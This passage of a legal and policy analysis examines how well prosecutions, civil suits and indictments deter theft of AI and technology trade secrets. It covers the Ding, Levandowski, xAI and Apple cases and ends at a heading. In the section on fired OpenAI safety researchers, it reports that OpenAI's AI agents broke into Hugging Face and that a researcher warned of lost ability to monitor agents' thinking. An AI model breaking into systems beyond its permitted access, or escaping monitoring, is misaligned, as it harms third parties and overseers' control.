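The missing day could mean that Ding serves more time than he would have under a sentence of a year and a day, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on terms longer than a year. In immigration law, however, a theft offence counts as an "aggravated felony" only if the sentence is at least one year, and that classification makes it very hard for a permanent resident to avoid deportation. Ding's lawyers still expected that the government would probably deport him.

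He must also pay Google a little over $189,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release. NDTV Profit, relaying KQED, reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Either amount is small for a senior engineer. The restitution is more substantial, but it equals about 13 months of the salary offered by the Chinese start-up that tried to recruit him.

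The case harmed Ding in ways beyond his prison term. According to the defence's memorandum, since his arrest he had lost his career, his marriage and his mental health, and he faced removal from a country where he had lived for 16 years and where his eight-year-old son is a citizen. The defence was seeking leniency, but none of these claims is implausible. Most of these harms began with the arrest in March 2024, two and a half years before he was sentenced. In October 2026, after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned his business network, MLex reported.

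### Sentences in other technology cases

Other engineers have received anything from a few months to several years. The sentences follow the seriousness of the charge only loosely.

Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty to one count of theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer. The files covered sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The Justice Department announced a sentence of 46 months in prison, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. His prison term was almost four times as long as Ding's, even though a guilty plea normally shortens a sentence. The obvious difference between the cases is the military use of the technology Gong took. If courts came to see the most capable AI models as military technology too, Gong's sentence might be a better guide than Ding's to what a thief of model weights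 should expect.

Hao Zhang, a Chinese professor, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing semiconductor technology from two American companies, according to Mealey's *Professor Sentenced To 18 Months' Imprisonment For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2020). He was convicted of both economic espionage and trade secret theft, and the Justice Department listed 12 completed counts of each, plus two of conspiracy. Someone convicted of many counts of economic espionage, the more serious offence, may therefore spend less time in prison than someone convicted of a single count of trade secret theft.

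Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took files before he left to found a company that Uber soon bought. No foreign government was involved. In *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors recommended 27 months, in the middle of the guideline range, and stressed the need to deter similar conduct. The judge sentenced him to 18 months but let him stay out of prison during the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. The chance of a pardon, which the model's four probabilities leave out, will rarely matter to an ordinary engineer but may matter to a wealthy one with powerful friends.

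An engineer on Apple's car project, Xiaolang Zhang, received the lightest of these sentences. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport in July 2018 as he was about to fly to China, where he planned to work for an electric car company. He pleaded guilty, and more than five years after his arrest a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and $146,984 in restitution. The court lowered his offence level by two in return for his help to prosecutors and then reduced the sentence further.

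Prosecutors in Taiwan have sought much longer sentences. In August 2025, they charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, and asked for terms of 14, nine and seven years. They brought the case partly under Taiwan's National Security Act, which protects a list of critical technologies, so the seriousness of the charge depended less on the company's financial loss. The sentences prosecutors request are an unreliable guide to the ones courts impose, as Ding's case shows, but a law like this avoids the problem of valuing a secret that nobody has used.

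### Leaving before the arrest

Zhang's colleague Weibao Wang also worked on Apple's car project. The FBI searched his home near San Francisco in June 2018. He told the agents that he had no plans to travel, then flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors announced charges against him in 2023 but had little prospect of bringing him to court, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

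For a thief who can go abroad, the chance of arrest depends heavily on a few days. Google told the FBI about Ding within days of discovering the theft, according to The Wire China. Officers searched his home and took his passport the day before his flight to Beijing, two months before prosecutors charged him. If Google had spent another week on its internal investigation, he would probably have been in China by the time the FBI was ready. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says he tried to flee. His one-way ticket is consistent with that, but he also had a company to run in China and had bought the ticket before he knew the FBI was involved.

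An insider who reaches a country that won't extradite him is about as safe from prison as a state operator. The four fugitives in the Cardozo sample, all of Chinese descent, made up about 2% of the defendants. That figure probably underestimates the share of thieves who escape, because it leaves out people who left before anyone opened a case and people charged under seal, whom prosecutors hope to arrest when they travel.

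A lab can affect the odds that an insider is punished. If it confronts an employee before calling the FBI, he has time to book a flight. Ding bought his ticket within a week of Google's first questions, though Google then knew too little to have an obvious reason to involve the FBI. A lab that finds an unexplained transfer of secret files also has to decide whether to question the employee or call the FBI first, before it knows much about what happened.

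### The expected punishment in numbers

The expected-punishment model can combine these stages, but only if someone supplies the numbers. The following inputs are invented. Suppose the lab has a 50% chance of detecting a theft and identifying the thief, and a 50% chance of then reporting him. Suppose also that the authorities have a 70% chance of arresting him once they know, and that a court convicts 80% of those arrested. Only the last figure has much evidence behind it. The chance of punishment is

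0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14

The expected prison term is this probability multiplied by the sentence. The table compares Ding's sentence of about 12 months with one of 70 months, close to what prosecutors asked for. The second row shows the results if the lab detects 90% of thefts.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment | Expected months, 12-month sentence | Expected months, 70-month sentence |
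|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 25% | 3.0 | 17.6 |

If a thief did think this way, the sentence prosecutors sought would have been a much stronger deterrent than better detection. Raising the sentence from 12 months to 70 multiplies the expected term by almost six, while raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 1.8. There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion.

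The later months of a sentence probably deter less than the first ones, so the 9.8 in the table overstates the effect of a 70-month sentence by an unknown amount.

The other reason is that the table counts only prison. Suppose that losing his job would be as bad for the thief as 18 months in prison, and that arrest by itself would be as bad as six. These figures are invented too. With 50% detection and a 12-month sentence, his total expected cost is

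(0.5 × 18) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 6) + (0.14 × 12) = 11.7 months

Lengthening the sentence to 70 months raises the total to 19.9 months. Keeping the sentence at 12 months but raising the chance of detection to 90% raises the total to 21.1 months. Detection now has the larger effect because it also raises the risk of dismissal. The longer sentence would again have the larger effect if the insider cared little about his job, perhaps because he had already decided to leave, as Ding had by the end.

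Raising the chance that a lab reports the thief from 50% to 90% would have the same effect on the expected prison term as raising the chance of detection by the same proportion. It would also be cheaper, since it requires a decision rather than a new monitoring system. However, it would not increase the thief's risk of losing the job, and a lab may prefer not to report for reasons such as embarrassment or the prospect of discussing its secrets in court.

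Delay reduces the expected punishment further. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. An engineer deciding whether to copy a file today would weigh an immediate opportunity against a prison term that might not begin until several new generations of AI models had made the file obsolete.

### The charge of biased enforcement

Critics of these prosecutions argue that investigators are too quick to suspect scientists of Chinese origin. The Cardozo study provides some of the main evidence. Its author classified defendants by name, checked ambiguous names against press coverage and had a second researcher review the results. People with Chinese names made up 17% of those charged before 2009 and 52% of those charged from 2009 on.

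That increase doesn't establish bias. The Chinese state may have been encouraging more thefts, and Lifhits describes recruitment programmes aimed especially at Chinese nationals and the diaspora. The US government had also made Chinese espionage a priority. Such a policy might be legitimate, but according to the study, it would uncover more offenders of Chinese descent while leaving fewer investigators to look for other offenders.

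The study labels a defendant "possibly innocent" if he was acquitted, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if he pleaded guilty only to making false statements. It found that 21% of Chinese defendants were possibly innocent, compared with 11% of those with Western names. These rates should be similar if prosecutors required equally strong evidence before charging each group, so the gap suggests that they accepted weaker evidence against Chinese suspects.

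The Chinese group included only two acquittals and eight dismissals, though, and the author used a one-sided statistical test, which makes it easier for a difference to count as significant. Prosecutors sometimes drop charges against a guilty defendant in exchange for testimony. Cases with a foreign connection may also fail more often because the witnesses and documents are abroad. The gap is good reason for concern about how prosecutors choose cases, but weaker evidence of deliberate discrimination.

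The difference in sentences is even harder to interpret. Defendants with Chinese names received sentences more than twice as long on average, but the author had no access to the confidential reports that judges use at sentencing and could not compare the seriousness of the crimes. The sentencing guidelines recommend more time for sending a secret abroad or benefiting a foreign government, so some gap would appear even if every judge were impartial.

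Individual cases show how investigations can go wrong. In May 2015, a dozen armed FBI agents arrested Xi at his home and accused him of sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater. The blueprints were for a different device, whose design was already public in a patent, and prosecutors dropped the case. They also dropped the case against Sherry Chen, a US government scientist accused of taking data on flood patterns, but her employer dismissed her anyway. The study argues that such cases fail because prosecutors file charges before the evidence is ready, sometimes because they fear the suspect will leave the country. Xi could have explained the blueprints if anyone had asked him first. Wang's departure shows that the fear is sometimes reasonable, but the authorities can sometimes seize a suspect's passport while they finish the investigation, as the FBI did with Ding.

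The dispute grew after November 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, which gave priority to economic espionage and other cases connected with China. Some of its cases were straightforward thefts, such as that of two researchers who went to prison in 2021 for stealing medical research from a children's hospital in Ohio to start a business in China. But of the 77 cases *MIT Technology Review* had counted by late 2021, only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities or US grant agencies.

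Several of those academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, after concluding that they could not prove them. Neither man had been charged with stealing a trade secret, so their cases are weak evidence of how reliably prosecutors identify people like Ding, though other scientists had good reason to find the prosecutions alarming.

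To measure that alarm, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Since participation was voluntary, worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. But the researchers also tracked scientists through the affiliations on their papers, and found that departures from the United States rose after the China Initiative began. The pandemic, tighter visa rules and better-funded jobs in China could explain part of that rise.

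The Justice Department has denied that prejudice drove its decisions. When members of Congress asked about Xi and Chen, it replied that the FBI and the prosecutors' offices had assured it that race and national origin played no part. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after a review. He said he had found no sign of bias in the decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also promised closer supervision of cases about academic grants. His review was internal, which makes it weaker evidence than an independent one, and it did not address the failure rates in the Cardozo study. The department continued to prosecute trade secret thefts linked to China after the initiative ended.

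For an AI lab, this affects security as well as fairness. Many of the researchers who build advanced models were born in China, and a lab that loses them to a Chinese competitor loses their know-how without any theft. Suspicion may also lower the chance of detection in the expected-punishment model. The Cardozo study argues that prosecuting people over minor misstatements discourages loyal Asian-Americans from talking to investigators. An employee who notices a colleague copying files may likewise say nothing if he fears becoming a suspect.

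## What do civil trade secret suits add to the threat of prosecution?

When a lab reports a theft to the FBI, prosecutors decide whether and when to charge anyone. The lab itself can decide to bring a civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), and it can sometimes sue the company that hired the thief as well as the thief. The Act isn't specific to advanced technology. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, the first company to win a verdict under it had sued over a fig jam recipe. AI companies have since begun to use it against each other.

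### How a suit works

An owner who files a complaint must show that the information is a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a set of posts by a lawyer who handles such cases. Improper means include breaking a duty of confidence and persuading someone else to break one, but working the secret out independently is lawful. Anyone who receives a secret from the thief is also liable if they knew, or had reason to know, how the thief got it.

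The DTSA uses the same definition of a trade secret as the Economic Espionage Act, but the owner doesn't have to prove whom the defendant meant to benefit. An employee who leaked a model's weights on principle could therefore lose a civil suit even if prosecutors could not convict him of theft. The owner also has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas prosecutors must prove theirs beyond reasonable doubt.

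In an emergency, the owner can ask for a temporary restraining order within days, and then for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. The Act also allows a judge to have federal officers seize property without warning the defendant. The owner must show that the defendant would probably ignore an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, and an owner who obtains a wrongful seizure can be liable for the damage. Judges rarely grant these seizures. Seizures would also do little about a copy in a foreign cloud account, because officers can seize only devices they can reach.

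Discovery comes next, and each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. An owner that wins at trial can obtain a permanent injunction and damages. The damages cover the owner's losses plus any gain to the thief that those losses don't already reflect, or the judge can set a reasonable royalty instead. For wilful and malicious theft, the judge can increase the award to as much as three times that amount. But the royalty is for disclosing or using the secret, so an owner whose stolen files sat untouched in a personal account may win an injunction and very little money.

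| | Civil suit | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to bring or drop it | The owner | Prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Main ways of getting evidence | Discovery, which also exposes the owner's files | Search warrants, subpoenas and witnesses |
| Main penalties | Injunction and damages | Prison, fine and restitution |
| Who pays for it | The owner | The public |

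Civil suits are not always faster than criminal investigations. The FBI searched Linwei Ding's home about eight days after Google learned of his pitch to investors in Beijing, and a civil judge could hardly have acted much sooner. But Google had to persuade the FBI to act, whereas it could have filed a civil suit on its own.

### Five days to a restraining order

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and worked on its Grok chatbot. In the summer of 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied its secrets to his personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and that he resigned three days later. According to Beck Reed Riden, the copied files allegedly included xAI's entire source code.

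xAI sued Li in late August 2025, and Judge Rita Lin issued a restraining order on September 2. The document, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), keeps the word "proposed" because xAI's lawyers drafted it and the judge signed it with changes. She gave Li three business days to hand over his devices, online accounts and passwords for a forensic examination of up to 14 days. He also had to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information, answer written questions under oath within a week and sit for a deposition within ten days.

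She also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that all its information in his possession was gone. For an engineer in this field, that is close to a ban on working, and xAI obtained it without a trial. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

Li's right to silence complicated the rest of the order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue some order, but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a criminal case. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to do that in civil suits as well as criminal cases. Judge Lin gave Li one day to say which demands he refused on this ground, and both sides six days to file arguments about them. She saw no apparent self-incrimination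 problem with the bans on using the files, deleting evidence and working on generative AI, so they applied at once.

A criminal investigation can slow a civil suit because the defendant has a right to stay silent and may use it on the questions the owner most wants answered, such as where the other copies are. A civil jury, unlike a criminal one, may infer from that silence that the answer would have hurt the defendant. A company has no right to stay silent and must still produce its records.

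### When the new employer did nothing provable

xAI sued OpenAI as well, in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession, and it accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material. Some had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and xAI argued that OpenAI was behind the thefts.

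Judge Lin dismissed this complaint in February 2026. Beck Reed Riden explains that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. It had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on bringing them. xAI had also kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, which protected its code but weakened its claim that OpenAI had used it.

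The judge gave xAI three weeks to refile. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On June 15 she dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she didn't consider asking a new hire to talk about past work to be encouraging theft. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

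California law makes such claims harder. Its courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. They also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which judges in some other states will restrain an employee whose new job is so similar that he will inevitably use what he knows. In California, an owner must point to an actual acquisition, disclosure or use. The DTSA also bars judges from stopping someone from taking a job, and any conditions they place on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. The order against Li rested on evidence that he had copied files. If he had only remembered the same methods, xAI would have had little evidence to show the judge.

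Proving use would have been difficult even if the case had continued. In older software cases, owners could often infer use from how a rival's product behaved. Autodesk, which makes design software, got past an early challenge by alleging that a rival's product contained the same odd bugs as its own. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an injunction in 2019 after its expert said that a start-up founded by its former chief executive could not have independently developed the driving abilities it displayed ten weeks after another WeRide employee left. Beck Reed Riden doubts that such inferences will work as well for AI models. Every leading lab keeps releasing new capabilities, and even the developers often can't explain where a particular one came from. A stolen training method may therefore be safer for a rival to use than stolen code.

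### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has got much further than xAI. On July 10, 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, who is OpenAI's head of hardware. The dispute is about hardware, and OpenAI is developing its first consumer device. TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini* lists battery design, power management and metalworking techniques among the disputed information.

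Apple's complaint, unlike xAI's, included an allegation that, if true, would connect the thefts to the hiring company. According to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026), Apple said that people already working at OpenAI had advised job candidates on what information to take and how to get around Apple's security controls.

Apple asked for an injunction on August 3 and for early discovery the next day. In mid-October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce interview guides, scripts and technical presentations from its hiring of former Apple staff, some within five days and the rest within 14. He also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and another OpenAI employee under oath, but refused it early access to OpenAI's hardware research. About two weeks later, he let Apple examine a personal Mac mini and Liu's activity since January 2026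 on AI tools including ChatGPT and Claude. An engineer's chatbot conversations may show how he used a file more fully than his email does.

At a hearing on October 14, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, a promise the judge can enforce, and agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, this gave Apple most of what it wanted. Apple got this three months after filing suit, while xAI got its order against Li in five days, but Apple was trying to restrain a large company with its own lawyers and experts.

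Early discovery also enlarged the case. Apple originally listed 104 trade secrets, and on November 30 it asked to amend its complaint to cover at least 481. Apple credited the early discovery for the new total, according to *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026). Apple now says Tan copied tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer. Realtid's *Apple* dates the copying to January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day. Tan has sworn that he took care to remove Apple's information from his devices. Apple says this is plainly false.

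OpenAI denies the claims and accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft. It also filed counterclaims on November 27, alleging that an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in December 2025 and returned six months later had sent confidential documents to personal accounts before going back. It had earlier put the number at more than a hundred files, including images of unreleased hardware. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the engineer presented information about its devices to Apple managers in July, the month Apple sued. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's secrets.

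No court has decided whether either company stole anything, and the trial is set for July 2027. Apple itself counted the 481 items, and some may not qualify as trade secrets. But the counterclaims show a risk of suing that is smaller with a prosecution. A company that sues a competitor over its hiring gives that competitor a reason to look for the same conduct by the plaintiff, and both have to disclose internal records.

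### Levandowski, sued and prosecuted

Waymo's suit against Uber is the clearest earlier example of a civil case and a prosecution over the same files. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, in January 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto, and Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Google.

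Within three months, Judge William Alsup barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors in dispute. Levandowski had relied on his right to silence and refused to help Uber defend itself. Uber fired him later that month. In February 2018, a few days into the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and promising to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its vehicles.

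Prosecutors charged Levandowski only in August 2019, two and a half years after Waymo sued. They got involved partly because Alsup referred the matter to them in May 2017, so the civil suit also increased his risk of prison. By the time Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count in 2020, he had lost his job at Uber and his role in its lidar work. The pardon in January 2021 spared him prison but could not undo those losses.

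Google brought a separate claim against him, mainly about his employment contracts and his recruitment of colleagues, and arbitrators awarded it about $179 million. He was one of the best-paid engineers in the industry, but he couldn't pay that much outright and filed for bankruptcy.

### Whom the threat of a suit deters

A suit adds another term to the expected cost of stealing. If s is the chance that the lab sues once it has detected the theft, the extra cost to the thief is

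d × s × (B + w × M)

Here d is again the chance of detection, B the harm that the suit does him before any verdict, w the chance that the lab wins money, and M the amount it can collect from him. The chances of referral and arrest don't appear, so he faces this threat even if the FBI has no interest in the case. For an ordinary employee, M can't exceed what he owns, so claiming more than that doesn't add to the threat. B may matter more, as when Li lost, within weeks, the job he was leaving xAI for.

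That should most deter someone who steals to get a better job. It does much less to deter a thief who leaves the country. A US judge can forbid him to use the files but can't easily punish him if he disobeys in Beijing. Weibao Wang, the former Apple engineer who flew to Guangzhou on the day of the FBI search, would have had little to fear from a suit except losing property he had left behind.

A hiring company can pay, and it cannot board a plane. Suppose a rival expects to gain G from a secret, and a court would value the damages at the same amount. If q is the chance that the owner detects the theft, sues and wins, the rival's expected bill is q × G. That is less than its gain unless it is certain to lose, so ordinary damages can't make the theft unprofitable. With the maximum addition for wilful theft, the bill becomes 3 × q × G, which exceeds the gain if

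q > 1/3

For a copied component, a court might well reach that figure. For a training technique that an engineer explains to his new team, q is probably far lower, as xAI's failure suggests. The calculation leaves out legal fees and the effect of an injunction, which could hurt a company about to launch a product more than damages would. The Apple case has also raised doubts about OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

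Companies' responses to a suit are easier to observe. Uber fired Levandowski, and OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer and promised not to use Apple's information. These decisions suggest that a suit can make a suspected thief a liability to the company that recruited him, but they came after the alleged thefts. If Apple's account of Tan is right, neither Uber's settlement nor Levandowski's prison sentence deterred a senior executive from copying files. Nobody has measured how many other executives they deterred.

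### Companies abroad

Motorola's suit against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, shows that a US court can award damages against a foreign company for trade secrets taken abroad. Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them, and then sold radios that competed with Motorola's. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017. In February 2020 a jury awarded it about $765 million, which the trial judge later reduced to about $544 million.

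In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the rule in section 1837 on foreign conduct also applies to civil suits. Damages under the DTSA can therefore include sales outside the United States if an act that furthered the theft took place in the country. Hytera met that condition by promoting the radios at American trade shows. The court upheld about $136 million in ordinary damages under the DTSA and a further award of twice that amount for wilful theft, but sent part of the separate copyright award back to the trial judge.

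Collecting the money was harder. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy three months after the verdict. The judge ordered Hytera to pay royalties on continuing sales, but Hytera did not make the first payment. It paid about $56 million in September 2023, only after the judge held it in contempt, according to Motorola's filings with the US securities regulator. That was roughly a tenth of the reduced award, and it went into escrow while the appeal continued, so Motorola could not yet spend it. Hytera later pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy to steal the technology.

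Hytera wanted to keep its American customers, which gave the judge some leverage. She would have much less over a Chinese AI company that trains its models in China and sells nothing in the United States. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing civil judgments, and its courts have enforced few American ones. Suing the Chinese government is harder still, because foreign governments are immune from most suits in US courts.

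### Employees who disclose safety concerns

The threat of a suit can also deter people the public might want to hear from. A researcher who thinks a lab is hiding a dangerous flaw in a model may be unable to explain it without describing something confidential. He may hesitate to speak even if the lab would lose in court or never sue. Money can also keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

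Congress anticipated part of this problem in the DTSA. Section 1833 gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law if he discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. He may also include a secret in a court document if he files it under seal, so the public can't read it. An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can share the secret with his lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, or they can't recover the extra damages or legal fees from those employees under the Act.

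The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, the public or independent safety organisations. It also doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law, which matters because many AI risks involve no violation of law. It protects the employee from liability under trade secret law but not from dismissal, and whether it also defeats a breach of contract claim is less certain.

A California law on frontier AI fills some of these gaps. Since January 2026, it has protected employees whose job is to manage the gravest safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, whether or not the lab has broken a law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with power to act, but not to outside evaluators.

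The limits became relevant around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

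Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had worked within the norms of the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's new model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

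OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it would go ahead with plans to place outside assessors in the company. It didn't publish the evidence, saying it generally kept employment matters private.

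Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers. But if employees don't know which conversations with an approved outside organisation could get them dismissed, the cautious ones will talk to it less, and METR's investigation depended on such conversations. Neither side has described a trade secret claim, and OpenAI did not need one to dismiss the researchers. METR is not a government body, so the DTSA immunity would probably not have covered what the researchers told it, unless they meant METR to pass the information on to officials.

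## Do indictments change the behaviour of state hackers who will never be tried?

A company that loses its secrets to a foreign army can't usefully sue it and has to rely on prosecutors. On May 19, 2014, US prosecutors announced charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, who were all out of reach in China. It was the first time they had charged a foreign state's own officers with hacking for commercial gain. The case began a series of untried indictments, meaning public criminal charges against people a court is unlikely ever to have in custody.

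### The officers of Unit 61398

The five men belonged to Unit 61398, a PLA hacking unit. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the conspiracy ran from 2006 to 2014 and had six victims: Westinghouse, U.S. Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, the American subsidiaries of the solar company SolarWorld, and a steelworkers' union.

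In 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China, one officer allegedly stole its designs for the plants' pipes and emails in which its executives discussed their dealings with a Chinese state-owned company. Another officer allegedly took thousands of SolarWorld's files in 2012, including its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. Unit 61398 had assigned another man to do programming for a state-owned company, including a secret database about the steel industry and American firms in it. Only some of this was technology, and much of the rest would have helped a Chinese company negotiate a deal or win a trade case.

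Prosecutors brought 31 counts against each officer, mostly for computer hacking, with one count of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft. The maximum prison terms add up to 227 years each, but prison is little threat to someone the FBI is unlikely ever to arrest. The charges could matter only through some other effect.

The officials who announced the charges had several aims. David Hickton, the chief federal prosecutor in Pittsburgh, said that "this 21st century burglary has to stop". Anderson's *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2014), a speech by a senior FBI official, describes charges as the next step after diplomacy and public exposure had failed. Attorney General Eric Holder wanted to distinguish spying for commercial gain from other intelligence gathering. Asked how the officers' hacking differed from the work of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he replied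 that all nations gather intelligence, but that these officers had used intelligence tools "to gain commercial advantage", according to eWeek's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*. China did not accept that distinction at the time. It summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, according to Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014).

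### More than 50 names and three arrests

The Justice Department has kept bringing such cases, increasingly against people connected with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. These are the best-known cases.

| Made public | Accused | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Five PLA officers | Five companies and a union |
| November 2017 | Three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company | Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble |
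| October 2018 | Ten people, including two officers of a provincial branch of the MSS | A US-French aerospace venture |
| December 2018 | Two members of a hacking group known as APT10 | Firms that manage other companies' computer systems |
| February 2020 | Four PLA members | Equifax, a credit-reporting company |
| July 2021 | Three MSS officers and a hacker | Companies, universities and governments |
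| March 2024 | Seven hackers linked to the MSS | Politicians, companies and critics of China |
| March 2025 | Two police officers and ten contract hackers, most of them from the company i-Soon | Religious organisations, journalists and government agencies, among others |

Security researchers had linked Boyusec to the MSS, but prosecutors did not openly accuse the company's employees of working for the state. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, point out that this let the Chinese government deny involvement. By 2025 prosecutors were more direct. The Justice Department (2025) described i-Soon as an "ostensibly private" company and charged its employees alongside two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

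Hinck and Maurer made the most careful count of arrests. From 2014 to May 2019, US prosecutors made public 24 sets of charges against 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and the authorities arrested 6% of them. None of the defendants was a high-ranking official. The Chinese cases in their list involve 24 people, and the authorities arrested two of them, neither a serving officer. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which aircraft files to steal, in June 2014. The FBI arrested Yu Pingan in 2017 over hacks of three American companies.

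The Chinese total rises to more than 50 people charged and three arrested when the later cases in the table are added, along with the case against Xu Zewei, a contract hacker whom Italy extradited in April 2026. The true total is higher, because this count leaves out several smaller cases and any charges still under seal. The count also includes some people, such as the Boyusec employees, whom prosecutors didn't publicly connect to the state.

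Prosecutors use trade secret law less in these cases than the allegations might suggest. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, studied 14 indictments of state and state-sponsored hackers. Ten described economic espionage, but prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act in only four. He suspects that they either lacked the evidence or didn't want to reveal how they had obtained it. Charges of unlawful computer access are simpler because they don't require proof that any particular file was a trade secret.

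### What a charge can do without a trial

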